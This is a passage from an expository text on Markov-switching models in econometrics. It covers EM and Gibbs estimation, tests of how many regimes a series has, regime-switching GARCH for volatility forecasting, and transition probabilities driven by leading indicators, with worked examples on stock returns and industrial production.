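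For forecasting, the difference in variance matters far more than the difference in means. Someone who knew this week's regime would forecast a return of 0.15% after a calm week and −0.28% after a turbulent one, a gap of 0.43 percentage points in a series whose weekly standard deviation is about 2.3. But the 95% range for a return is roughly 3 percentage points either side of the mean in a calm week and nearly 7 in a turbulent one.

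A forecaster also has to recognise the switch in time. With the final estimates, the filtered probability of turbulence is 8% in week 8 and 57% in week 9, whereas the smoothed probabilities, calculated with hindsight, are 74% and 95%.

### Why the likelihood never falls

For any list of regimes S, the probability of the returns equals the joint probability of returns and regimes divided by the probability of the regimes given the returns. Take logarithms and average over all possible lists, weighting each by its probability under the old parameters. The log likelihood at any parameter values θ then splits in two:

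log L(θ) = A(θ) − B(θ)

A is the average of log P(Y, S; θ), and B is the average of log P(S | Y; θ). The maximisation step picks the θ that maximises A, so A cannot fall. B is already at its maximum at the old parameters, because an average of log probabilities is highest when the probabilities inside the logarithm match those used for the averaging. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for example, 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.7. Changing the parameters therefore cannot raise B, so the log likelihood, A − B, rises by at least as much as A does.

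Programmers can use this to check their code. As Kole points out, a fall in the likelihood means the code has a mistake, unless the fall is only rounding error.

### Starting points and false peaks

EM guarantees only that the likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next. If the likelihood has several peaks, EM usually converges to one near its starting point, even if another is higher. If the two regimes start with identical parameters and are equally likely in every week, all the smoothed probabilities are 50%, both regimes receive the same new mean and variance, and the algorithm never separates them. Kole advises starting with clearly different regimes, for instance with one volatility three or four times the other, and with a high probability of staying in each. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and compare the results.

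EM also slows down as it approaches a peak. In Kole's example, the first three steps raised the log likelihood by 86 points, and the other 45 raised it by 27. Many programs therefore use EM to get close to the peak, then switch to a quasi-Newton search, which estimates the curvature of the likelihood from changes in its slope and can take longer, better-aimed steps. In the Python library statsmodels, Fulton's *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.regime_switching.markov_switching* takes five EM steps by default and then up to 100 quasi-Newton steps. It can also try random starting points, but only if the user asks for it, so the default result comes from a single start.

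Boldin explains that when each regime has its own variance, the likelihood has no upper limit. If a regime contains only one observation and its mean equals that observation, the likelihood keeps growing as the regime's variance shrinks towards zero. The height of the normal curve at that observation is about 40 for a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 4,000 for 0.0001. Such a solution fits one data point perfectly but has no value for forecasting, so analysts discard it and look for the highest peak at which every regime has a reasonable variance.

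Every peak of the likelihood also has a second peak of equal height, because swapping the two regimes' labels, along with their parameters, leaves the likelihood unchanged. With three regimes, each peak is one of six equivalent peaks. This does no harm in EM, which converges to one of them, and the analyst can name the regimes afterwards.

### Gibbs sampling

The interchangeable names cause more trouble in Bayesian estimation. A Bayesian analyst combines a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the parameters before the analyst sees the data, with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. Gibbs sampling draws from the posterior by alternating between two steps, much as EM does, but with random draws in place of averages. It draws a regime for every period given the parameters, then draws the parameters given those regimes, and repeats this thousands of times.

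Early versions of the sampler drew each week's regime separately, given the regimes of all the other weeks. When regimes persist, the regimes of the neighbouring weeks almost determine the one being drawn, so the list of regimes changes very slowly from one round to the next. Chib (1996), in *Calculating posterior distributions and modal estimates in Markov mixture models*, showed how to draw the whole list at once. The sampler runs the filter forwards, draws the last regime from its filtered probability, and then works backwards, drawing each earlier regime with probability proportional to P(sₜ = i | Yₜ) pᵢⱼ, where j is the regime already drawn for the following week.

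Given a list of regimes, we count the transitions in it and add them to the prior counts to get the distribution from which we draw the transition probabilities. Suppose the prior is equivalent to having seen ten transitions from the calm regime, nine of which stayed there, and the list contains 980 that stayed and 20 that left. The new p₁₁ is then drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 989 and 21, whose mean is 0.979. With more than two regimes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta.

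The draws show how uncertain each parameter is without relying on a large sample. Chib applied the method to the movements of a fetal lamb, counted in 240 five-second intervals. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability that an active spell continues was 0.69. The Gibbs draws had a similar mean, 0.66, but their interval ran from 0.32 to 0.92.

But if the regime labels swap partway through the draws, the average for "regime 1" mixes values from the calm and turbulent regimes. One remedy is to require that regime 1 always have the smaller variance.

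### Boldin's re-examination of the output model

Boldin fitted Hamilton's two-regime output model to revised GNP data, starting the search from many points. The table lists the peaks Boldin found, with growth in per cent a quarter.

| Sample | Mean, low regime | Mean, high regime | Probability, low to low | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–1984 | −0.31 | 1.14 | 0.75 | −177.73 |
| 1952–1984 | −1.57 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −175.61 |
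| 1952–1984 | −2.09 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −175.56 |
| 1952–1994 | −1.55 | 0.81 | 0.24 | −210.27 |
| 1952–1994 | −2.11 | 0.77 | 0.00 | −210.47 |

The first row is close to Hamilton's published estimates. The other two peaks for the same period have likelihoods more than eight times as high, and their low regime is a sudden collapse in output that lasts little more than one quarter. When Boldin extended the sample only to 1986, the recession-like peak disappeared but the other two remained.

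Only the lowest of the three peaks therefore closely matches the official recession dates. Yet that peak describes business cycles best. Its parameters, when applied to data up to 1994, identify the mild recession of 1990–91, which the higher peaks miss. An economist can reasonably prefer it based on prior knowledge of what recessions look like, but the growth figures alone would not lead to that choice.

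Changing the estimation method doesn't solve this problem. Boldin notes that EM and Gibbs sampling use the same likelihood, and that a prior strong enough to favour one peak makes it unclear whether the results come from the data or the prior.

Boldin's own solution was a model with three regimes, each lasting at least two quarters, that always move from recession to rapid recovery to normal growth and back to recession. Mean growth is −0.48% a quarter in recessions, 1.70% in recoveries and 0.66% in normal times. These estimates varied much less when the sample changed. Across three other periods, the recession mean stayed between −0.28% and −0.59% and the recovery mean between 1.66% and 1.83%.

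The greater stability comes partly from the restrictions. Boldin had to hold the chance of leaving normal growth constant after the first two quarters, because otherwise growth in the "recession" regime turned positive. Even with this restriction, the likelihood had a higher peak that depended on implausibly small variances. Boldin describes the work as a search for a specification that gives plausible business cycles, so a plausible result is not independent evidence for three regimes.

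### How many regimes?

A likelihood-ratio test would seem the natural way to choose between one regime and two, or two and three. The statistician doubles the difference in the models' log likelihoods and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

The chi-squared distribution is not valid for testing the number of regimes. If there is only one regime, the transition probabilities have no effect on the likelihood, so no amount of data can identify them, and their estimates can take whichever values best fit some accidental pattern. The usual theory also assumes that the likelihood falls away smoothly in every direction from a peak near the true parameters, but here it is flat in some directions wherever the two means are equal. The same problems arise in testing two regimes against three.

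Hamilton's survey describes several replacements. One is a criterion by Smith, Naik and Tsai that balances fit against the number of parameters. With N regimes, k regression coefficients in each, and Tᵢ for the sum of the smoothed probabilities of regime i, the analyst chooses the N that gives the smallest value of

MSC = −2 log L + Σ Tᵢ(Tᵢ + Nk)/(Tᵢ − Nk − 2)

The second term penalises regimes that rest on few observations. With three regimes and two coefficients in each, a regime with 100 expected observations adds 115 to the criterion, 15 more than its number of observations. A regime with 10 expected observations adds 80, which is 70 more than its number of observations.

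For the weekly stock returns, the criterion is about 8,170 with two regimes and would be about 8,480 with a single normal distribution, so the two-regime model is clearly better on this measure. But this comparison is a weak test, because two regimes would also do better if returns simply had more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, or if volatility drifted gradually.

A test by Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger requires estimating only the model without regimes. For each observation, it computes the direction in which a small change in a parameter would improve the fit. These directions should be unrelated over time if the parameter is constant, but those of neighbouring observations will tend to agree if it switches between persistent regimes. To check whether the agreement is stronger than chance, the analyst repeats the calculation on many series simulated without regimes. Bayesians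 instead compare how probable the data are under each number of regimes, averaging over the prior on the parameters.

### Errors that are uncorrelated but not independent

Kole's estimates suggest that the model may be misspecified. Two standard formulas for the standard errors should roughly agree in a large sample if the model is right. They agree for the means and the transition probabilities, but for the standard deviation in the turbulent regime, one gives 0.164 and the other 0.024. A possible cause is that volatility also varies within each regime, so that large shocks tend to follow large ones. The shocks would then be uncorrelated but not independent.

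Boubacar Maïnassara, Bra and Rabehasaina (2026), in *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models*, use the method of moments in this situation. They choose the parameters so that the model's average products of values one period apart, two periods apart and so on match those in the data. Unlike EM and maximum likelihood, this method does not need a formula for the distribution of the shocks. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values and are approximately normally distributed in large samples, provided that the dependence between shocks fades quickly enough and very large shocks are rare enough. They also show how to estimate the standard errors.

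Their simulations indicate how much dependence between shocks affects the precision of the estimates. In 1,000 artificial series of 2,000 observations each, the estimates of a coefficient whose true value was 0.2 had a standard deviation of 0.026 with independent shocks and 0.027 when volatility came in clusters. The standard deviation rose to 0.045 for shocks of the form wₜ²wₜ₋₁/√3, where the w's are independent standard normal variables. These shocks are uncorrelated but still partly predictable, because someone who knew wₜ₋₁ could predict a third of their variance.

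Boubacar Maïnassara and colleagues also fitted the model to hourly changes in wind speed near Berlin in January 2024. No formal test was available for choosing between two and three regimes in their setting, so they chose two because the results were easier to interpret. A quiet hour is followed by another quiet hour 55% of the time, and a volatile hour is almost never followed by another volatile one. The regime persistence ρ is about −0.45, so the regimes alternate from hour to hour instead of forming the long calm and stormy spells that the wind record seems to show.

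Another limitation for forecasters is that the method estimates the parameters without specifying the distribution of the shocks, which the Hamilton filter needs to infer the current regime.

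## US stock returns, 1926 to 1986: three levels of variance

In Kole's model of weekly share prices, the evidence for two levels of volatility was much stronger than the evidence that prices fell in the turbulent regime. Kim, Nelson and Startz (1998), in *Testing for mean reversion in heteroskedastic data based on Gibbs-sampling-augmented randomization*, used a model in which only the variance switches. The excess return in month t, meaning the return above the interest on Treasury bills, is

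yₜ = μ + σ(sₜ)εₜ

where μ is a constant mean and εₜ is a standard normal shock. The standard deviation σ(sₜ) takes one of three values, depending on the regime. Past data therefore say nothing about whether next month's return will be above or below average, but they do help to predict how far from average it is likely to be.

### Testing for mean reversion when the variance changes

Kim and colleagues needed the model for a test. Returns are mean-reverting if high returns tend to precede low ones and low returns to precede high ones, in which case past prices help to predict future prices. A common measure is the variance ratio:

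VR(k) = variance of k-period returns / (k × variance of one-period returns)

If returns are uncorrelated over time, the variances of successive periods add and the ratio is one. Mean reversion cancels some of the variation and pushes the ratio below one. For k = 2, the ratio is one plus the correlation between neighbouring returns, so a correlation of −0.2 gives a ratio of 0.8.

In the 1980s several economists found variance ratios well below one over horizons of many years. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated that about 40% of the variation in three- to five-year returns was predictable. The Depression and the war years strongly influenced such estimates. In *Testing for Mean Reversion in Heteroskedastic Data II*, Kim and Nelson ask whether the large returns from those years are information or noise.

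Myung Jig Kim, Nelson and Startz (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, had already found that the pattern came mainly from 1926 to 1946. After 1946, the long-horizon ratios for annual returns above inflation or the interest rate rose to about three, which is the opposite of mean reversion. (The Kim of the 1998 paper is Chang-Jin Kim.)

To test whether chance could explain a low ratio, they shuffled the annual returns 1,000 times, which destroys any pattern over time, and recomputed the ratio each time. But shuffling also spreads the volatile returns of the 1930s over more than a century. In the real data these returns are consecutive, so the ratio depends heavily on the order of a few years' returns. They therefore shuffled the 1930s separately from the other years. For 19-year returns, this raised the share of shuffled series with a ratio as low as the real one from 17% to 23%.

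In their 1998 paper, Kim and colleagues replaced the hand-picked decade with the three estimated regimes. They used Gibbs sampling to draw a regime for every month, then divided each return by the standard deviation of its regime to put all months on the same scale. With these standardised returns, they built shuffled series that preserve the pattern of variance and recomputed the variance ratio. Repeating this over many draws accounts for uncertainty about the regimes.

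They found that tests that ignore the changes in variance detect mean reversion too often. When they standardised the returns, the variance ratios for 1926 to 1986 moved closer to one. Weak evidence of mean reversion remained for a portfolio that weights all companies equally, and almost none for one that weights them by market value. A constant mean is therefore a reasonable assumption for these data.

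### Calm, medium and high variance

Estima's *MSVARIANCES.RPF*, a worked example for RATS, estimates the model on 732 monthly returns of the equal-weighted portfolio, after subtracting their average. statsmodels gives the same estimates. The last two columns below are derived from the transition probabilities.

| Regime | Variance | Standard deviation, % a month | Probability of staying | Expected duration, months | Long-run share of months |
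|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.0012 | 3.5 | 0.975 | 39 | 38% |
| Medium | 0.0040 | 6.3 | 0.969 | 32 | 50% |
| High | 0.0311 | 17.6 | 0.951 | 20 | 12% |

The market moves from the medium regime to the calm one with probability 0.019 and to the high one with probability 0.012. The estimated probability of moving directly between the calm and high regimes is practically zero in either direction. According to Estima's notes, this often happens in models with three variance regimes.

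Weighting the three variances by these shares gives a long-run variance of 0.0061, or a standard deviation of 7.8%. The high-variance regime accounts for 60% of that variance, although it covers only one month in eight.

The data also contain the least information about that regime, because its smoothed probability is high in only a few periods. The probability of staying in it has a standard error of 0.032, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to the maximum of one. The expected duration could be as short as nine months or far longer than the estimated 20.

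### Forecasting the variance

The variance forecast for k months ahead is the average of the three variances, weighted by the forecast probabilities of the regimes:

hₜ₊ₖ = Σ P(sₜ₊ₖ = j | Yₜ) σⱼ²

Suppose the market is in the high-variance regime now. Next month it stays there with probability 0.951 and moves to the medium regime with probability 0.049, so the forecast variance is 0.951 × 0.0311 + 0.049 × 0.0040 = 0.0298, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 17.3%. Multiplying by the transition matrix again gives the probabilities two months ahead, which are 0.904 for high, 0.095 for medium and 0.001 for calm, and the standard deviation falls to 16.9%. The table continues the calculation, with standard deviations in per cent.

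| Regime now | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Medium | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| High | 17.3 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 7.8 |

Because monthly returns are uncorrelated, the variance of a whole year's return is the sum of the twelve monthly variance forecasts. Ignoring compounding, the forecast standard deviation for the coming year is 54% if the year starts in the high-variance regime and 15% if it starts in the calm one.

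These figures assume that the forecaster knows the current regime. Suppose instead that the Hamilton filter gives a 90% probability of the calm regime and a 10% probability of the medium one, so the forecast standard deviation is 4.0%. The market's return then comes in 20 percentage points below average. Such a low return is almost impossible in the calm regime, so the filter now gives 78% to the medium regime and 22% to the high one. The forecast standard deviation for the next month rises to 9.9%. A second return this low raises the probability of the high regime to 89% and the forecast standard deviation to 16.4%.

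Because of the zero in the transition matrix, a forecaster who was certain that the market was calm would have to attribute the first fall to the medium regime, however large it was, and would forecast only 6.5% for the following month.

### Same point forecast, different distribution

Because the mean is the same in every regime, identifying the regimes cannot lower the model's RMSE. Detecting any benefit requires a measure that evaluates the whole forecast distribution.

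One such measure is the logarithmic score, the average logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the return that occurred. With the estimates above, someone who knew each month's regime in advance would score 0.32 higher than someone who always used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.8%, which means the density at the actual return would typically be 38% higher. A real forecaster would gain less, though Guidolin (2012) notes in the survey *Markov Switching Models in Empirical Finance* that density forecasts can still be good despite errors in timing the regimes.

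If the regime is unknown, the forecast distribution is a mixture of three normal curves with the same mean. Compared with a single normal curve of the same variance, the mixture has more probability in the middle, because of the calm regime, and more in the tails, because of the high-variance regime. The probability of a return within 2 points of the mean is 30% under the mixture and 20% under the single curve. A return more than 25 points below the mean should occur about once in 108 months under the mixture, but once in 1,400 months under the single curve.

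Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for any normal distribution. For the mixture it is

3 × Σ πⱼσⱼ⁴ / (Σ πⱼσⱼ²)²

which comes to 9.8 here. The fraction exceeds one whenever the variances differ, so changing variance produces fat tails even though every shock is normal.

Risk managers often summarise the lower tail by the Value-at-Risk, which at the 1% level is the amount that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. Measured from the mean, it is about 8.5% for the coming month if the market is calm and 41% if it is in the high-variance regime. The single normal curve gives 18% in both cases.

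### When the mean switches too

In *Linear and Nonlinear Predictability in Investment Style Factors*, Chincoli and Guidolin (2017) tested whether stock returns themselves are easier to predict when the mean also depends on the regime. They compared Markov-switching and threshold models with linear ones and with a forecast that always equals the past average return. They used returns on the US market and on four portfolios built around investment styles, such as buying small companies and selling large ones.

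At all three horizons, the Markov-switching models had the best accuracy overall, but their improvement over the past average was too small to be statistically significant. Two simple strategies that used the forecasts to choose between portfolios still earned more than the same strategies based on past averages, even after trading costs. Both results can hold because choosing between portfolios depends more on ranking their returns correctly than on predicting the size of each return.

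### GARCH: variance that moves gradually

The standard alternative for changing variance is GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986. With yₜ now measured from its mean, the usual version is

hₜ = ω + αyₜ₋₁² + βhₜ₋₁

where hₜ is the forecast variance for period t and ω, α and β are positive numbers. A large return in either direction raises the next forecast, and the effect then fades. Several periods ahead, the gap between the forecast and the long-run variance ω/(1 − α − β) shrinks by the factor α + β each period.

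Both GARCH and the three-variance model produce fat tails and squared returns that are correlated over time, although the returns themselves are not. In the three-variance model, the correlation between one month's squared return and the next month's is 0.24.

The two models differ in how a new return changes the forecast. With α = 0.10, β = 0.85, and ω set so that the long-run standard deviation is again 7.8%, a fall of 20% raises the GARCH forecast from 4.0% to 7.5%, and a second one raises it to 9.5%. The switching forecast rose to 9.9% and then 16.4%, because the second fall settled which regime the market was in. A single, much larger fall can raise the GARCH forecast above the switching forecast. The switching forecast can never exceed 17.3%, its value when the high regime is certain, but the GARCH variance grows with the square of the return, so the GARCH forecast has no ceiling.

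If the variance jumps between levels, a single GARCH equation can capture the jumps only through α and β. Marcucci (2005), in *Forecasting Stock Market Volatility with Regime-Switching GARCH Models*, points to excessive persistence, with α + β so close to one that forecasts become too smooth and too high. Chaudhary (2026), in *Multi-Scale Markov-Switching GARCH*, reports a different problem with the euro-dollar exchange rate from 2021 to 2025. The estimated α was 0.30, at least three times its usual value for currencies, so the forecasts overreacted to single shocks. Chaudhary attributes this to ignoring regimes.

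### Joining regimes and GARCH

A natural step is to give each regime its own ω, α and β:

hₜ = ω(sₜ) + α(sₜ)yₜ₋₁² + β(sₜ)hₜ₋₁

But hₜ₋₁ depends on last period's regime and on hₜ₋₂, which depends on the regime before that, and so on back to the start. Two regimes produce 1,024 possible variances after ten periods, and K regimes produce Kᵀ after T periods. In the output model, the Hamilton filter could merge histories that shared their last five regimes, but it can't do so here because every history has its own variance, which is known as the path-dependence problem.

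One solution is to drop the hₜ₋₁ term, which leaves a model called ARCH. Estima describes a version by Hamilton and Raul Susmel in which the variance depends only on the current regime and those of the last few periods. Three regimes and two lags give 27 combinations, few enough for the filter to track. But ARCH may need many lags to replace one GARCH term.

In 1996, Stephen Gray kept the GARCH term but used an approximation: after each period, he averaged the regimes' variances, weighting them by their probabilities. The next period's calculation therefore starts from the same variance for every possible sequence of past regimes.

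Markus Haas, Stefan Mittnik and Marc Paolella solved the problem in 2004 by running a separate GARCH process for each regime at all times:

hₖ,ₜ = ωₖ + αₖyₜ₋₁² + βₖhₖ,ₜ₋₁

Each variance now depends on past returns and on its own past values, but not on past regimes. The Markov chain determines only which of the K variances applies in each period. The filter therefore needs just K densities at each date, and the likelihood is exact.

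Suppose the daily variance, in squared percentage points, is 0.5 in the calm process and 4 in the turbulent one. The parameters are ω = 0.02, α = 0.03 and β = 0.93 for the calm process, and 0.20, 0.12 and 0.83 for the turbulent one. After a 3% fall, the calm variance becomes 0.02 + 0.03 × 9 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.76, and the turbulent variance becomes 4.60. If the filter's probability of turbulence tomorrow is 30%, the overall variance forecast is 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 4.60 = 1.91.

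The drawback of this solution, as Chaudhary notes, is that volatility does not carry over from one regime to the next. When turbulence begins, the variance jumps to whatever value the turbulent process had reached while another regime was in force.

### Tests against GARCH and other single-regime models

Ardia, Bluteau and colleagues (2018) ran the largest of these tests in *Forecasting risk with Markov-switching GARCH models*. They applied the parallel-process model with two regimes to 426 US stocks, 11 stock indices and 8 exchange rates, and forecast the lower tail of returns on 2,000 days between October 2008 and November 2016. They compared the two-regime model with single-regime GARCH under several distributions for the shocks.

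For individual stocks, switching improved forecasts one day ahead. For the indices, it helped only if the shocks had a normal distribution, and a single-regime model with fat-tailed shocks did about as well. For exchange rates, switching was generally unnecessary, and at five and ten days the single-regime models were better on one measure of the 1% Value-at-Risk. Regimes therefore help partly by producing fat tails, which a forecaster can get more simply by changing the distribution of the shocks.

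The advantage also tends to shrink at longer horizons. In Marcucci's comparison on the US stock market, a switching model with normal shocks was best at short horizons. Beyond one week, ordinary GARCH models that let falls raise the variance more than gains do tended to forecast better. *Forecasting crude oil market volatility* (He, 2015) found switching GARCH more accurate overall on daily data, but not on weekly or monthly data. The plain GARCH model gave the best Value-at-Risk forecasts.

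In *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods*, Blake, Gandhi and Jakkula (2025) used a different benchmark. They measured each day's volatility from five-minute price changes, then forecast it from its averages over the last day, week and month. They compared a version with fixed coefficients with one whose coefficients depended on a Markov regime. The table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, for one-day-ahead forecasts and for five-day forecasts made by feeding each day's prediction into the next.

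| Period | Fixed, one day | Switching, one day | Fixed, five days | Switching, five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to May 2018 | 3.40 | 3.12 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| May 2018 to September 2020 | 35.35 | 36.22 | 67.06 | 64.70 |
| September 2020 to April 2025 | 8.63 | 7.66 | 16.97 | 16.67 |

For forecasts one day ahead, switching cut the error by 8% in the first period and 11% in the last, but raised it by 2% in the middle one, which includes the March 2020 market crash. This is possibly because the model inferred its regimes from a five-day average of volatility, which is slow to reflect a sudden change. For forecasts five days ahead, most of the gain in the calmer periods disappeared. Blake and colleagues also tried a method without a Markov chain, which grouped stretches of the data by their estimated coefficients. It had the lowest one-day error in all three periods.

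Conte and Ceretta (2018), in *O MRS-GARCH supera os modelos do tipo GARCH para previsão?*, made 200 one-day forecasts for the Brazilian stock index. Plain GARCH was slightly better for the 5% Value-at-Risk and switching GARCH for the 1% level. But 200 forecasts are too few to settle much. Losses should exceed a correct 1% forecast on only two of those days, so one unusual day could change the ranking.

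Larger samples from other markets favour switching more clearly. Panagiotidis, Papapanagiotou and Stengos fitted 27 GARCH specifications, with up to three regimes, to 292 cryptocurrencies, and found that models with changing parameters did better for a wide range of them. In Chaudhary's test on 31,152 hourly observations of the euro–dollar rate, the rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility was 0.537 for switching GARCH and 0.526 for plain GARCH. The difference is small, though highly statistically significant because the sample is so large. The regimes are only part of the reason for it, since the switching model also combined three time scales and used outside indicators of market stress to adjust its transition probabilities.

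## US industrial production, 1948 to 1991: a leading indicator that shifts the odds of a turn

In Hamilton's output model, an expansion has a 9.6% chance of giving way to recession in the next quarter, however long it has lasted and whether new orders are rising or collapsing. Forecasters rarely believe that this chance is constant. They watch leading indicators, such as building permits, share prices and the gap between long and short interest rates, because these tend to turn before the economy does.

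In 1994 the economist Andrew Filardo kept Hamilton's model but let a leading indicator change its transition probabilities. He applied it to the monthly growth of US industrial production, which is a narrower measure than total output but is published every month.

### Transition probabilities that vary

Let xₜ be the growth of the leading indicator in month t, in percentage points above or below its average. With high growth as regime 1 and low growth as regime 2, the chance of leaving high growth and the chance of staying in low growth are

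p₁₂,ₜ = 1/(1 + exp[−(a₁ + b₁xₜ₋₁)])

p₂₂,ₜ = 1/(1 + exp[−(a₂ + b₂xₜ₋₁)])

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between zero and one. If b₁ and b₂ are zero, the probabilities are constant and the model is Hamilton's.

Only the prediction step of the Hamilton filter changes. It now uses a different transition matrix each month:

P(sₜ = j | Yₜ₋₁) = p₁ⱼ,ₜ P(sₜ₋₁ = 1 | Yₜ₋₁) + p₂ⱼ,ₜ P(sₜ₋₁ = 2 | Yₜ₋₁)

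where Yₜ₋₁ now includes the indicator's past values. One small difficulty is where to start. A changing matrix has no single long-run share of time in each regime, so programs often use the shares implied by the first month's matrix, a choice that EViews' *User's Guide* calls somewhat arbitrary.

### The estimates

According to Estima, Filardo's published results contain clear errors, and the data he supplied do not reproduce them. Later work uses a data set that Kim and Nelson reconstructed in 1999. statsmodels gives these estimates for it, with growth in per cent a month:

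| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth, high regime | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mean growth, low regime | −0.87 | 0.15 |
| Variance of the shock | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| a₁ (leaving high growth) | −4.36 | 0.75 |
| b₁ | −1.77 | 0.51 |
| a₂ (staying in low growth) | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| b₂ | −0.99 | 0.57 |

Both slopes are negative, so a fall in the indicator makes high growth more likely to end and low growth more likely to continue. Each one-point fall multiplies the odds of leaving high growth by exp(1.77), or about 5.9.

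The next table shows how this affects a forecast. The last three columns omit the autoregressive terms and use an assumed filtered probability of high growth of 95% for last month.

| Indicator, points from its mean | Chance of leaving high growth | Expected low-growth spell, months | Predicted probability of low growth | Growth forecast | Probability of low growth if production then falls 0.5% |
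|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2% | 2.9 | 3% | 0.47% | 8% |
| 0 | 1.3% | 6.2 | 5% | 0.44% | 13% |
| −1 | 7.0% | 15.1 | 11% | 0.36% | 24% |
| −2 | 31% | 39 | 34% | 0.05% | 57% |

The indicator also helps to recognise a turn. A 0.5% fall in production looks like an ordinary bad month if the indicator is at its mean, but more likely than not signals low growth if the indicator is two points below its mean. The effect on the point forecast is smaller. A one-point drop in the indicator from its mean lowers the forecast by 0.08 points, in a series whose monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.70.

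The expected spell lengths in the table apply only if the indicator stays constant. A low-growth spell has an expected length of 15 months if the indicator stays one point below its mean throughout, but 1 + 0.934 × 6.2, or 6.8 months, if the indicator returns to its mean after one month.

Letting the indicator change the transition probabilities, instead of holding them constant, raises the log likelihood of Estima's version of the model from −594.8 to −587.2. Both versions have two regimes, so the usual likelihood-ratio test is valid. The test statistic is 15.2, and by the standard theory chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 2,000 samples.

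Adding the indicator also changes the regimes. With constant probabilities, mean growth in the low regime is −1.42% a month and a spell lasts about four months, so the regime covers only steep falls. With the indicator, mean growth in the low regime rises to −0.90% a month. A weak reading of the indicator makes low growth more plausible in advance, so the model can assign milder declines to that regime.

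The estimates for the low regime are less reliable than those for the high regime because the sample contains few months of recession. Estima points out that the estimated probability of staying in recession was often close to one through most of the 1960s, but those months had no real effect on the estimate of b₂ because the economy was almost certainly not in recession. The 95% confidence interval for b₂ includes zero. If a₂ is held at its estimate, the interval implies a low-growth spell of 6 to 44 months when the indicator is one point below its mean.

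Filardo scaled down growth rates before 1960 to match the lower volatility of later years. Estima objects that this also changes their mean, which is a problem in a model that identifies regimes by their means.

### Estimation when the probabilities vary

The EM algorithm usually updates a transition probability with a ratio that gives a single number, but this model requires a probability that varies with the leading indicator. Diebold, Lee and Weinbach's *Regime switching with time-varying transition probabilities* (1993, published as a book chapter in 1994) adapts the algorithm to estimate it.

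The expectation step uses each month's own transition matrix but is otherwise the same. It produces wᵢ,ₜ₋₁, the smoothed probability of regime i last month, and mᵢᵢ,ₜ, the smoothed probability of regime i in both months. The maximisation step then has to choose aᵢ and bᵢ so that

Σ (mᵢᵢ,ₜ − wᵢ,ₜ₋₁pᵢᵢ,ₜ) = 0

Σ xₜ₋₁(mᵢᵢ,ₜ − wᵢ,ₜ₋₁pᵢᵢ,ₜ) = 0

The first condition makes the predicted number of stays in the regime equal the expected number. The second makes the monthly prediction errors uncorrelated with the indicator. If the probability is constant, the first condition alone gives the old ratio. Otherwise aᵢ and bᵢ appear inside an exponential in every term, so they have no closed-form solution. This is a logistic regression in which each month's outcome is a fraction instead of a yes or no.

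A program doesn't have to solve the two conditions numerically in every round, because any step that raises the function being maximised also raises the likelihood. Estima's program takes one such step per round, a method called generalised EM. The log likelihood was −645.5 at the first iteration, −587.2 at the fifth and −585.9 at the fiftieth.

*Efficient Score Computation and Expectation-Maximization Algorithm in Regime-Switching Models* (2022) covers a wider class of models, in which the transition probabilities may also depend on several past regimes and on past values of the series. Its algorithm for the expectation step avoids errors caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

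### Phases that age

The odds of a turn can depend on how long the current regime has lasted instead of on an outside indicator. Durland and McCurdy built such a model of US output in 1994, and Filardo and Gordon (1998), in *Business cycle durations*, also list constant transition probabilities as a weakness of switching models.

A model in which the chance of a switch depends on the regime's age is still Markov if the state is defined as the regime together with its age, up to some maximum. Hamilton's lags are handled the same way, by redefining the state. With two regimes and a maximum of eight quarters, there are 16 states. From "recession, third quarter" the economy can move only to "recession, fourth quarter" or "expansion, first quarter". After the eighth quarter the probabilities stop changing.

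Suppose the chance that a recession ends follows a logistic curve, rising from 12% after its first quarter to 31% after its fourth and 69% after its eighth. A new recession then lasts four quarters on average, about the same as in Hamilton's model. In the first quarter a forecaster would expect three more quarters of recession, and in the fourth quarter only 1.4 more. If the chance were a constant 25%, the forecaster would expect three more in both quarters.

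A regime's age has one advantage over an indicator because its future values are known for as long as the regime lasts. But the forecaster has to infer when the regime began, and only completed phases provide evidence of how phases end. Hamilton's sample contains seven recessions, which is very little evidence for estimating how the probability of a recession ending changes with its age.

### Indicators and shocks that carry news about the regime

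Filardo's filter uses the indicator only to predict the next regime, but the indicator may also be evidence about the present one. If orders collapse because a recession has already begun, they contain information that isn't yet in the production data, and the filter doesn't use it. Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, showed that the usual estimates remain valid if the indicator is uncorrelated with the current regime once the series itself is taken into account. Otherwise, the analyst has to model the indicator and the series together.

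Most studies use last month's indicator and assume that a one-month lag is enough. Filardo warns that it isn't if the series responds to the regime with a delay. Analysts usually can't check for such a delay directly because they can't observe the regime.

The standard model also assumes that the regimes are independent of the shocks to production. But a strike or a financial panic might cut this month's output and also push the economy into recession. To allow for this, economists use a hidden variable that puts the economy in the low-growth regime whenever it falls below a threshold. They let the random movements in this variable be correlated with the shocks to production.

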